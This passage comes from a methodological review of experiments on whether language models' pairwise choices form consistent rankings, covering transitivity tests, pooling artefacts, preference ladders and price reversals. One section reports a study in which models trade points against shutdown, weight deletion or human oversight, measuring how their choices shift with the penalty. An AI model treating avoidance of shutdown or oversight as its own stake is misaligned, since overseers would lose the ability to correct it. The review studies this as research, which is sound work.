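When testers estimate choice probabilities from repeated answers, chance alone can create violations of transitivity. Suppose a model ranks three options x, y, z and chooses the higher-ranked option in each pair 60% of the time. With 11 answers per pair, the majority choices will form a cycle about 19% of the time, not much less than the 25% expected from coin tosses. With 101 answers per pair, the figure falls to about 2%. These calculations assume that the answers are independent. Experimenters testing people make this more plausible by putting unrelated questions between the comparisons. Testers can do the same for a language model by asking for each comparison in a separate conversation.

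Wasson and colleagues read the choice probabilities from the model's first token, which avoided sampling error and let them check the inequalities directly. But the result is still pass or fail, so three probabilities of 0.501 around a cycle count as a violation just as three of 0.99 do. Reporting the size of the violation would distinguish these cases.

Chawla and colleagues measured size with the average *deficit* in strong stochastic transitivity. They ordered the options by average win rate, took every group of three in that order, and calculated

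max[max(P(x over y), P(y over z)) − P(x over z), 0].

Probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 give a deficit of 0.1. Since a deficit can't be negative, sampling errors don't cancel out, and the average deficit will usually be above zero even if the condition holds exactly. To find out how large a deficit to expect in that case, they built a *null model*, which simulates answers based on a single ranking. They fitted a curve that converts the gap between two options' average win rates into a choice probability, requiring only that the probability never fall as the gap grows and that it equal 1/2 at a gap of zero. They used this curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, each with as many answers per pair as the real data, and counted how often the simulated deficit was at least as large as the observed one.

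This null model is more flexible than Bradley-Terry because it doesn't fix the shape of the curve. But it gives every pair with the same gap the same choice probability, so it excludes options with unequal noise, like those in the Thurstone example. A low p-value (few simulated deficits as large as the real one) could therefore come from cycles or from unequal noise. The average win rate also only approximates utility.

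A high p-value from a test that assumes transitivity would not show that the choices are transitive, since there may have been too few answers to detect a violation. The test in Toyoda (2026), *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead assumes that weak stochastic transitivity fails, and concludes that it holds only if every possible failure fits the answers poorly. The statistic must exceed about 4.23 at the 5% level, whatever the number of options. If a model picks the higher-ranked option 60 times out of 100 in each of three pairs, the statistic is 4.03, just short of the threshold. With 70 out of 100, it is 16.5. In a long list, a single group of three closely matched options can prevent confirmation.

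*Bayesian model comparison* can also provide evidence for or against transitivity. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, divided the probability of a language model's answers under a transitive model of choice by their probability under a model that allowed any choice probabilities. They treated a ratio, or *Bayes factor*, above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

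The Bayes factor can be higher for conditions that rule out more. With five options, as in that study, 12% of possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy the weak condition and 5% fit a mixture. If all sets are equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor can therefore reach about 8 for the weak condition and 20 for the mixture. With three options, 75% of sets satisfy the weak condition, so the Bayes factor can't exceed 1.33, which is too low to count as substantial evidence for weak stochastic transitivity, however many answers there are.

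### Pooling over prompts and orders

Testers often average choice probabilities over several prompts, or over both orders of a pair, before testing them. If the choices pass the *mixture test* under every prompt, their average also passes, because an average of mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings. But choices that fail under every prompt can pass once averaged. Suppose a model always chooses x over y, y over z and z over x under one prompt, and always makes the opposite choices under another. The choices form a perfect cycle under each prompt, but the averages are all 0.5, which passes the mixture test and the weak and strong conditions.

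Pooling can also produce a violation of weak stochastic transitivity when each set of choices satisfies it separately. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which P(x over y), P(y over z) and P(x over z) are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set of choices and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. The first set fits the ranking x, y, z and the second fits y, z, x. Their averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle. Pooling can cause violations of the strong condition in the same way, so Chawla and colleagues repeated their test within each of the eight combinations of prompt and order, with a new null model for each.

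Averaging over orders makes the 90% threshold much harder to reach. If a model picks the studio with probability 0.98 when it comes first and 0.70 when it comes second, the average is 0.84, below the threshold. In Song and colleagues' 2026 study, models met the strict thresholds much more often before the two orders were averaged.

When each order is tested separately, a model can pass by choosing according to position. If a model always picks the first option listed, and a tester lists x before y, y before z and x before z, its choices will always fit the ranking x, y, z and pass every test. If the tester reverses each pair, the choices will fit z, y, x just as well. The tester can detect this habit by checking whether both orders produce the same ranking, but not by counting passes.

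Even with one prompt and one order, a choice probability is an average over many conversations. A model might choose as if it had one cycle of preferences in half of them and the opposite cycle in the other half. Since each conversation supplies only one answer, the tester would see a probability of 0.5 for each pair and could not distinguish this model from an indifferent one. Asking about all three pairs in the same conversation could reveal the cycles, but the model would then see its earlier answers.

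## Do separate pairwise choices form a single ranking?

When capable language models choose between two options at a time, their choices usually come close to forming a single ranking, often with a few exceptions. Four studies measured how close, and their conclusions seem to conflict, partly because they used different options, models and tests.

| Study | Models | Options | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
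| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 | 500 outcomes | Cycles in under 1% of groups of three for the largest models |
| Song and colleagues (2025) | 10 | Five sets of five gambles | Evidence against transitivity in 11 of 600 tests |
| Chawla and colleagues | 7 | 50 items in each of four domains | More violations than one noisy ranking would produce |
| Wasson and colleagues | 5 | Six sets of seven moral violations | One ranking fits 36 of 60 sets of choices |

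### What the four experiments found

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-weight and five proprietary models. They averaged the answers over both orders of each pair, drew groups of three outcomes at random, and measured how often the preferences formed a cycle. Cycles were much rarer in models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. These models were also more decisive, and a fitted utility function predicted more of their held-out choices. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

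Song and colleagues gave ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 gambles that look harder to rank. One set ran from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, in steps of 1/24 and 25 cents. The psychologist Amos Tversky used similar gambles in 1969 to produce cycles in people's choices. Someone who ignores the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles will choose the larger prize each time, but may choose the better odds when comparing the first and last gambles. Tversky reported that some people did this, although Regenwetter and colleagues later reconsidered the data and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence of individuals with intransitive preferences.

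The Llama models made 60,000 choices, with each pair written in six formats and 20 answers per pair in each format. Song and colleagues calculated 600 Bayes factors, 300 to test weak stochastic transitivity and 300 to test a mixture of rankings. Eleven gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture. All 11 came from versions that Meta had trained to chat or follow instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of them occurred when the prompt gave the odds as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize.

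Chawla and colleagues tested open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on city populations, isotope half-lives, jokes and dilemmas about a runaway car. In every combination of prompt and order they report, the deficit in strong stochastic transitivity was larger than a single noisy ranking would produce. For a typical combination, the excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. An excess of 0.09 means that the shortfall in how often the top option of three beat the bottom one was, on average, nine percentage points larger than noise would explain.

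Wasson and colleagues asked models which of two short stories described the morally worse act. In one pair, a boy throws rocks at cows and a student copies a classmate's exam answers. Each story violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. The stories formed six blocks of seven, from the most to the least severe, and the models saw every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model. The number of sets that passed each test varied widely.

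| Model | One ranking fits | One ranking fits, every choice at least 90% certain | A mixture of rankings fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

### One cycle is enough to fail

Much of the difference between the Mazeika and Wasson results comes from how strict the tests were. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles. Wasson and colleagues required all 21 choices in a set to fit one ranking, so a set failed if even one of its 35 groups of three formed a cycle. Of the 60 sets, 24 failed, but they contained only 39 cycles in total. That is 1.9% of the 2,100 groups in all 60 sets, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. GPT-5.2 had two cycles in 420 groups, or 0.5%, which is in the range that Mazeika and colleagues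 reported for the largest models they tested.

The models in *Utility Engineering* would do badly on the stricter test. A list of 500 outcomes contains 20,708,500 groups of three, so a model whose choices form cycles in only 0.1% of them would have more than 20,000 cycles. A single ranking might still predict nearly all of that model's choices, but none could reproduce every one.

The 90% threshold is even harder to meet. DeepSeek V3.2's choices formed a single ranking in nine sets but never met the threshold, because at least one of the 21 choices in each set was less than 90% certain.

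Chawla and colleagues used a condition that a model can violate without producing any cycles. Their results for DeepSeek-R1 14B suggest how this happens. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but the rankings they fitted to this model's choices put it third in some cases and 41st in the most common one. Suppose a model places Denver third in 40% of conversations and 41st in the other 60%, and always ranks the other cities correctly. It then makes these choices:

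- the 5th largest city over the 20th, 100% of the time
- the 20th largest city over Denver, 60% of the time
- the 5th largest city over Denver, 60% of the time

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be 100%, so the model violates it. But the majority choices contain no cycle, and a ranking with Denver in 41st place agrees with all of them. The violations in this study therefore don't show that a developer couldn't find one ranking that predicts each model's usual choices. Some are cycles, however, such as the one involving the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

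### Widely spaced options hide local disorder

The outcomes in *Utility Engineering* range from receiving $10 to an asteroid causing global devastation. Such wide spacing can keep cycles rare, just as it can raise held-out accuracy. Suppose a model follows a ranking of 500 options, except that it chooses arbitrarily between any two options 40 or fewer places apart. Three options can then form a cycle only if the middle one is within 40 places of both the others. On average, a quarter of such groups do, so the overall cycle rate is 0.9%. This model would match the result for the largest real models even though it has no stable order within any stretch of 41 options.

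Cycles are much more likely with a short list of similar options. Suppose a model ranks seven options and chooses at random only between neighbours. Its choices form a cycle whenever it reverses two neighbouring pairs in a row. The six neighbouring pairs can turn out in 64 ways, and 21 of these avoid a cycle, so the model's choices would fit a single ranking only 33% of the time.

Wasson and colleagues deliberately used similar stories. Within a block, people's severity ratings differed by roughly one point on a five-point scale. We should therefore expect more cycles than with a varied list, even from an equally consistent model.

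But near-ties probably don't explain all the cycles. In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 both produced a cycle among the same three stories in both orders, and Llama 4 Maverick did so in one order. In these stories, a staff member interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general says publicly that he would never buy an American product. If cycles came only from arbitrary answers to close pairs, it would be surprising for models from three developers to share one of the 35 possible groups of three. Something about these stories seems to make models weigh them differently depending on which two are compared.

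### Averaging can create a ranking

Researchers often average a model's answers over many items before reporting its moral values. To see how averaging affects the results, Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 choice probabilities for each pair of principles (six blocks in two orders) and repeated their tests.

Four of the five models now fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, and their rankings were almost identical. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked all seven principles identically, and no two of the four models placed any principle more than one position apart. Most people in an earlier experiment had also put physical care first and loyalty last. From these averages alone, a reader could easily conclude that the models share a stable moral hierarchy that is fairly similar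 to people's.

The separate sets of choices don't support that conclusion. Gemini's averages fit a mixture of rankings, but none of its 12 sets does. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, each model's averaged ranking doesn't match the ranking from any of its own sets. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but their detailed results list its averaged ranking for both orders of the fourth block. Llama 4 Maverick was the exception, with 11 cycles in its averages and no more than five in any separate set.

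Averaged choices can fit a mixture even when the separate sets of choices don't, because opposite tendencies cancel out. Something like this happened with Gemini in the fifth block, where reversing the order of the stories almost exactly reversed the ranking.

Wasson and colleagues call the shared hierarchy an artefact of averaging. That is fair for the exact rankings, but less fair for the top and bottom places. Of the 36 separate sets that fitted a ranking, 28 had physical care in first or second place, and 20 had authority and loyalty in the last two, so the averages partly reflect a pattern common to many of the sets.

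Averaging over blocks also hides differences in how a model ranks the principles. The stories differ between blocks, so the rankings can differ too without the model being inconsistent. For example, it might rate swerving to run over a squirrel as worse than cheating strangers at cards, but hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler as less bad than bribing a landlord. Averaging the two orders of one pair is easier to defend, because the stories are the same and only their positions change. Wasson and colleagues averaged over both blocks and orders, so their averages can't separate the effects of story and position. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over orders but did not merge different outcomes into broader principles, so only part of this criticism applies to them.

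Averaging over orders probably made the Llama models look better than they were. If a model always picked the gamble listed first, each gamble in a pair would receive ten of the 20 answers. These counts would give a Bayes factor of about 19 in favour of a mixture of rankings, close to the maximum of 20, even though the model had ignored the gambles. The Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity would be 1, which is inconclusive. Song and colleagues found that the mixture was consistently the better model for Llama's base versions, which had no chat training. Choosing by position or at random would produce the same result, so it is weak evidence that those versions ranked the gambles at all.

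Averaging can't account for the violations that Chawla and colleagues found, since these remained when both the prompt and the order were fixed.

### Facts, values and the choice of models

Intransitive choices also occur in questions that have correct answers. All seven models in the study by Chawla and colleagues violated strong stochastic transitivity when comparing city populations. Moral dilemmas produced the largest excess of the four domains in six of the seven models. The median excess across models was 0.078 for the dilemmas, 0.024 for jokes and 0.017 for populations.

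A model may make intransitive factual choices because it doesn't use one fixed estimate for each item. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein found that GPT-4o repeated its mistakes when they rephrased or translated a question, but often gave inconsistent answers to substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. A model may likewise estimate Denver's size differently when comparing it with New York than when comparing it with a small city. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices, 13.8% of the groups of three that included Denver violated the strong condition, compared with 5.7% of all groups. This suggests confusion about particular cities more than a general tendency to guess.

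Judging the quality of text can produce cycles too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of preferences between long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 1.9% for moral stories, because the study excluded groups in which one answer had already won two comparisons, which makes a cycle impossible. Still, they give no reason to think moral questions are uniquely hard to answer consistently.

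Differences between models also explain part of the disagreement. Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest cycles in their largest models, some of which were far bigger than any that Chawla and colleagues tested. Wasson and colleagues used the same stories for every model, and GPT-5.2's choices fitted a ranking in ten sets, while Llama 4 Maverick's did in four. But capability doesn't help equally with every subject. Qwen 3.6 35B had almost no excess violations on city populations but one of the larger excesses on the moral dilemmas.

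Song and colleagues suspected that chat training caused the violations in their Llama models. Chat training can't explain why the other three studies had different results, because all the models in those studies had received it.

Reasoning before answering might reduce violations, but Wasson and colleagues had to switch it off to read the choice probabilities. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work by Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of several axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, although models that used additional reasoning tokens complied much better. But in the experiments by Chawla and colleagues, OLMo 3 7B wrote out its reasoning and still had the largest excess in all four domains. It was also the smallest model, so its size may have outweighed any benefit from reasoning. None of the four studies included the strongest models available in late 2026,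 which may well produce fewer cycles.

### One ranking or several?

Chawla and colleagues proposed that a model's choices come from several rankings, each consistent on its own. They compared such a model to a parliament whose members vote differently. To test this, they fitted up to five rankings to each model's choices in each domain. Each ranking had its own Bradley-Terry scores, its own share of coin-toss answers, and a weight for how often the model used it.

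In 19 of the 28 combinations of model and domain, the fit gave substantial weight to more than one ranking, although four of those fits had technical problems. Results varied even within a model family. On the moral dilemmas, one ranking was enough to describe the choices of Gemma 4 31B, which spared children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. Describing Gemma 3 12B's choices took about two rankings, and neither followed such a clear principle.

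Extra rankings always improve the fit to choices already seen, so the test was to predict held-out choices, with a fifth of the pairs held out at a time. In most cases, several rankings predicted at least as well as one. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

Wasson and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since a single ranking fitted 36 of their sets and a mixture of rankings fitted 13. Both results can be right because "fitting" means different things in the two studies.

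One difference is that Wasson and colleagues required a mixture to reproduce all 21 probabilities almost exactly. Probabilities of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90 fail this test, even though a mixture can predict them very well, with about 0.97, 0.97 and 0.93. At least three of the eight sets that followed one ranking with 90% certainty failed the mixture test, so failing it is not good evidence of disorder. The model that Chawla and colleagues fitted can produce only probabilities that a mixture allows, but it can still predict choices outside that range more accurately than its rival does.

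Chawla and colleagues also compared their mixture with a single ranking that was easier to beat than the one Wasson and colleagues tested. Wasson and colleagues counted a single ranking as fitting whenever it agreed with the majority choice in every pair, whatever the size of the majority. Chawla and colleagues used a single Bradley-Terry ranking, in which the scores also determine the size of every majority. For example, the model that moves Denver between third and 41st place passes Wasson's test for one ranking and also the test for a mixture. But no set of Bradley-Terry scores gives its probabilities of 100%, 60% and 60%, so several rankings would predict its choices better than a single Bradley-Terry ranking.

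Chawla and colleagues fitted their rankings to answers pooled over four prompts and both orders, although they had kept these separate when testing for violations. If a model ranks jokes one way when playing a professional comedian and another way otherwise, the pooled answers are a mixture of two rankings, but the prompt determines which one the model uses. When Wasson and colleagues pooled the two orders, a mixture fitted much more often than when they tested each order separately. The pooled Llama choices also mostly favoured a mixture. Fitting several rankings within one prompt and one order would show how much of the variety remains when the question stays the same.

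Multiple rankings can't explain all the violations of strong stochastic transitivity. In the nine combinations where Chawla and colleagues needed only one ranking, such as Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, the choices still violated it more than their null model allowed. Some options may produce noisier choices than others, or the noise may be correlated across options. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish these possibilities from multiple rankings. They suggest looking for independent evidence of the fitted rankings in models' reasoning traces or internal activity.

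## Do choices stay consistent when an option is improved or priced?

Tests of transitivity usually assume nothing about how a model should rank the options. A tester can also build in part of the ranking by making one option an improved version of another. Suppose a model picks the art studio over the bike path in 60% of conversations. The tester then adds a free kiln to the studio and changes nothing else. If the kiln makes the studio better, the model should pick the improved studio over the bike path at least 60% of the time.

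This holds even if the model's choices come from a mixture of rankings. Call the studio A, the studio with a kiln A+, and the path B. Every ranking that puts A+ above A and A above B also puts A+ above B. So if all the model's rankings put A+ above A,

P(A+ over B) ≥ P(A over B).

If the model picks A+ over A only 97% of the time, the triangle inequality still limits the fall to three percentage points. No single ranking or mixture of rankings can produce a larger fall in the true choice probabilities, so such a fall is a more serious failure than a violation of strong stochastic transitivity, which a mixture can produce.

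Comparing A+ with A directly is a weaker test. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* applies it to pairs of portfolios in which one has a higher expected return and less risk. A model passes if it is more likely to pick the better portfolio than the worse one. But passing on every pair doesn't show that the model's choices across different pairs are consistent with each other.

### Ladders of better and worse options

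Ajayi and colleagues used seven versions of each outcome to test whether models choose an option more often as it improves. They started from the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* and dropped those with no clear direction of improvement, such as a rise in the number of Hindus, and those that varied only in quantity, such as sums of money. For each of the 146 outcomes that passed screening, Claude Opus 4.6 identified a property that made it attractive or unattractive, then wrote three worse versions and three better ones. Each set of seven forms a *ladder*, with the original as the middle step. One ladder runs from a person feeling "a faint flicker of contentment" for ten minutes, through "A human is happy for ten minutes", to ten minutes of happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt.

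People reviewed the ladders and flagged 35 for revision. GPT-5.5 then judged all 146 in three ways:

- It compared every pair of steps in both orders, and 123 ladders passed by getting at least 95% of the answers right.
- It judged ten times whether each step changed only the intended property, and 124 ladders stayed in.
- It sorted the seven shuffled versions from worst to best, and 109 ladders came out in exactly the intended order.

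One hundred ladders passed all three tests. The check on the intended property was lenient, because it removed a ladder only if there was strong evidence against at least four of its six steps. Only nine ladders passed this check outright, and results for the other 115 it kept were inconclusive. The audit therefore gives good evidence that the steps are in the right order, but weaker evidence that nothing else changes between them.

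Ajayi and colleagues then compared each step with the 30 outside statements, asking about each pair ten times in each order. Each combination of a ladder and an outside statement gave a curve of seven choice probabilities, so each model produced 3,000 curves. A curve passed if the probability never fell from one step to the next.

### How often the curves fell

When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when they compared each step with a statement outside the ladder, the probability of choosing the step rose or held steady all the way up in only 59.5% of the curves. In one example from Ajayi and colleagues, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between a person's happiness and saving an alligator from death. Its probability of choosing the happiness fell when "mild, low-key happiness" became plain happiness, and fell again at the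 top step.

Six models were tested, each with reasoning off and on. The table gives the percentage of curves that never fell and the percentage with a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Never fell, reasoning off | Never fell, reasoning on | Upward trend, off | Upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
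| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

In five of the six models, reasoning raised the share of curves that never fell, most of all in GPT-5.4 Nano. Model size had no such clear effect. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning on or off, and Llama 3.1 8B without reasoning scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherent values emerge with scale. The evidence is limited because GPT-5.4 was the only family they tested at several sizes, and they suspect that its smaller models gained coherence by training on the outputs of larger ones.

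A difference in scoring exaggerates the contrast between 97.3% and 59.5%. The first figure is the success rate for single answers, while a curve fails if any of its six steps goes down. If the direct comparisons are also scored all-or-nothing, so that a ladder counts only when every answer is right, models succeed in 817 of 1,500 cases, or 54%.

Results also varied by subject. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about lives and species never fell, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. That may be true, but the evidence is limited, since the test used four ladders about lives and species, three about personal freedom and only one about religion.

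### How many falls could be noise?

A measured curve can fall by chance even if the true choice probabilities always rise. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a passing curve with the values 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90. Suppose these are a model's true choice probabilities and the tester collects 20 independent answers at each step. The number of times the model picks the ladder option at each step is then binomial, and the chance that these seven counts never decrease from one step to the next is 40%, so a perfectly consistent model would fail the test 60% of the time.

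Flat curves are even more likely to fail by chance. A model that was exactly indifferent at every step would fail 99.8% of the time. A model that picked the ladder option 98% of the time at every step would still fail 89% of the time, because a single answer that differs from the rest makes the curve fall unless it comes at the first step.

The real answers were probably much less noisy than in the calculations above, because the models ran at temperature 0. Ajayi and colleagues report that most choice probabilities were close to 0 or 1. If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, sampling noise would cause no falls, and each choice probability could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether its answers in the two orders agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 would have been very unlikely to pass on 80% of its curves if even 2% of its answers had been random. Noise could still matter where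 a model is close to indifferent.

Ajayi and colleagues describe two checks that would help, but they don't report results for either. One resamples each curve 2,000 times and measures how often the resampled curve never falls. The other counts only falls too large for sampling error to explain.

Differences in wording could make the choice probability fall between steps even without sampling noise. In the happiness ladder, the third step has 22 words and the fourth has seven. A model that favours longer descriptions could be less likely to choose happiness at the fourth step than at the third, even though it recognises that the fourth is better. A tester could average over several paraphrases of each step to show whether the falls come from the property or from the phrasing. A model with incomplete preferences might also choose arbitrarily between happiness and an alligator's life at several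 steps.

The test is also too easy in one respect, because a flat curve passes. A model that always preferred the outside statement would score 100% without responding to any improvement. Those choices are consistent, since no amount of extra happiness for ten minutes has to outweigh a much larger benefit, but they make scores hard to compare. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its curves were notably flat, with the fewest upward trends of any model. Reasoning reduced the share of upward trends in all six models in the table, so some of reasoning's apparent benefit may come from flatter curves.

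The opposite problem affects GLM-4.5 Base, a model without chat training that scored only 10.1%. Ajayi and colleagues read its choices from token probabilities, which almost never tie, so a tiny dip could make a curve fail even if it would have looked flat with sampled answers. One of their appendices instead attributes the low score to a strong trend in the wrong direction. That is hard to reconcile with their trend test, which checked only for upward trends and found one in 87.4% of this model's curves.

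### Softer measures of the same curves

Three less strict measures better show how badly the curves failed. *Isotonic regression* finds the never-falling curve closest to the observed one, and R² measures how well it fits, with 1 being perfect. If the fifth value in the example above were 0.45 instead of 0.65, just below the fourth value of 0.50, the curve would fail the strict test but have an R² of 0.997. Across all the models, R² averaged 0.932. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a never-rising curve and kept the better of the two fits, which can only raise R². Even so, seven random values from a normal distribution would have an average R² of no more than 0.53.

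The trend figures in the table come from the *Jonckheere-Terpstra test*, which tests for an overall rise in the individual answers. It detected a rise in 77.2% of curves. This figure may be too high, because the test assumes the 20 answers for each pair are independent, and at temperature 0 many are near-copies.

The last measure is the held-out test described earlier, in which the true order of the steps predicted choices better than shuffled orders did. The difference was significant for 95.1% of ladder-model combinations after correction for the number of tests, so models nearly always respond to the improvements in some way. A developer could reasonably expect a much better option to be chosen at least as often, but with less confidence for a single step up the ladder.

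### Raising the stakes or the cost

Testers can also vary one feature of a decision without assuming which choice is right. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, placed nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent selling smart-home services decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. The price of the upgrade rises over five levels, from an insignificant fee to half the customer's monthly pension. A consistent agent might always recommend it, never recommend it or switch once as the price rises, but it shouldn't switch back.

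They wrote each level in five paraphrases and collected 100 answers to each at temperature 0.7. After averaging over the paraphrases, they calculated

M = N / (T − E),

where N is the difference between the first and last rates, T is the sum of all the movements between neighbouring levels, and E is the back-and-forth movement expected from sampling noise. For rates of 10%, 30%, 60%, 50% and 80%, N is 0.7, T is 0.9 and E is about 0.07, so M is 0.85. On the strict test used for ladders, the same curve would simply fail. If the reversals are no larger than noise would produce, M is set to 1.

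Only five of the 27 combinations of model and job scored below 0.9. In the smart-home job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. GPT-5.4 recommended it less often as the price rose to the fourth level, then more often at the fifth.

These results look much better than those for the ladders, partly because the measure is more forgiving. The noise correction assumes that the true rate is the same at every level. When the rates are far apart, noise rarely reverses their order, so subtracting E makes a real reversal look smaller than it is. Averaging over paraphrases also removes falls that occur under only one wording. That suits measuring how a model responds to price, but a deployed agent receives a single wording. At one level of one job, changing only the wording moved a model's rate by 99 percentage points.

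Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They told eight models to score as many points as possible in a game where picking 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion of the model's weights or human oversight, rated from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 brought free time instead. They collected 50 answers at each of the 11 levels for each model in each version, giving 48 curves.

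The level had a statistically significant effect on choices in 23 of the 48 curves. Mikaelson and colleagues counted only five as showing meaningful coherence. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the three points until the chance of deletion reached 50%. They classed 26 curves as showing no trade-off and, in a separate classification by shape, 22 as unstable.

Five is a poor estimate of how many curves were consistent, because a curve counted as coherent only if it moved in one direction through all 11 levels, with no allowance for noise. Suppose a model's true probability of picking 3 fell evenly from 100% to 0%. With 50 independent answers per level, random variation would make the observed curve reverse somewhere about six times in ten, and Mikaelson and colleagues would call it unstable. Of the 22 unstable curves, 17 had a significant trend. GPT-4o's response to losing some of its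 capabilities was classed as unstable even though its choice rate varied by 90 percentage points.

Many of the curves with no trade-off were flat, which is also consistent. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, never changed its choice at any level in the six games. Since the prompt told models to maximise their points, a model that always picks 3 may simply be following instructions.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

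A model that prefers one option to another should also put a higher price on it, but people often don't. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) traces the evidence to experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic in 1971, which Grether and Plott later made well known among economists. The experimenters offered people a gamble with a high chance of a moderate prize and another with a low chance of a large prize. For example, the two might be a 90% chance of $10 and a 30% chance of $30, which are both worth $9 on average. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern called a *preference reversal*. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports the same pattern for delayed payments, where people tended to choose the earlier payment but value the later one more.

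Language models do this too. In an experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, the models chose between the gambles in 28 such pairs and, in separate conversations, named a selling price for each gamble. Let c be the probability that a model chooses the safer gamble and v the probability that it prices the safer gamble higher, with ties split evenly. A randomly drawn choice then disagrees with a randomly drawn pair of prices with probability

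c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

If c is 0.8 and v is 0.35, this is 0.59. The average was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest.

Those averages include disagreement caused by random answers. If a model were indifferent in both tasks, c and v would both be 0.5, and its choices and prices would disagree half the time without any systematic conflict. Random errors tend to cancel out in the average of c − v, which equals the difference between the rates of the two kinds of disagreement. At the lowest reasoning settings, choosing the safer gamble while pricing the riskier one higher accounted for 38.9 percentage points, and the opposite pattern accounted for 9.5. The models therefore chose the safer gamble about 29 percentage points more often than they priced it higher. At the highest reasoning settings, the gap was still 20 points.

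Disagreements were rare when one gamble was plainly better than the other, so the models weren't generally unable to compare gambles. They may give more weight to the size of the prize when asked for a dollar value and to the chance of winning when asked to choose. The models could also have learned the pattern from the many published descriptions of preference reversals in people.

### Do a model's prices fit together?

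The prices a model states can be inconsistent with each other as well as with its choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short description of a traveller's or renter's priorities and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In some conversations, the model stated the most the person would pay for one item. In others, it was shown two items with listed prices and stated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the two.

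The most the person would pay for each flight should be consistent with the price change that would make the two flights equally attractive. Suppose a model says that the person would pay up to $400 for flight X and $450 for flight Y, and the listed prices are $300 and $380. X is worth $100 more than its price and Y is worth $70 more, so Y would need to be $30 cheaper to match X. If the model instead says that Y could cost $20 more and still match X, its first answers favour X and its second favours Y.

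To test all the answers together, Ford and colleagues fitted one dollar value to each item, choosing the values that best reproduced the answers. They did not restrict how these values depended on features such as travel time or room size. The test statistic was the root-mean-square difference between the model's mean answers and those implied by the fitted values. To see how large this error would be from noise alone, they simulated 2,000 sets of answers from a perfectly consistent model with the same random variation and fitted new values to each set.

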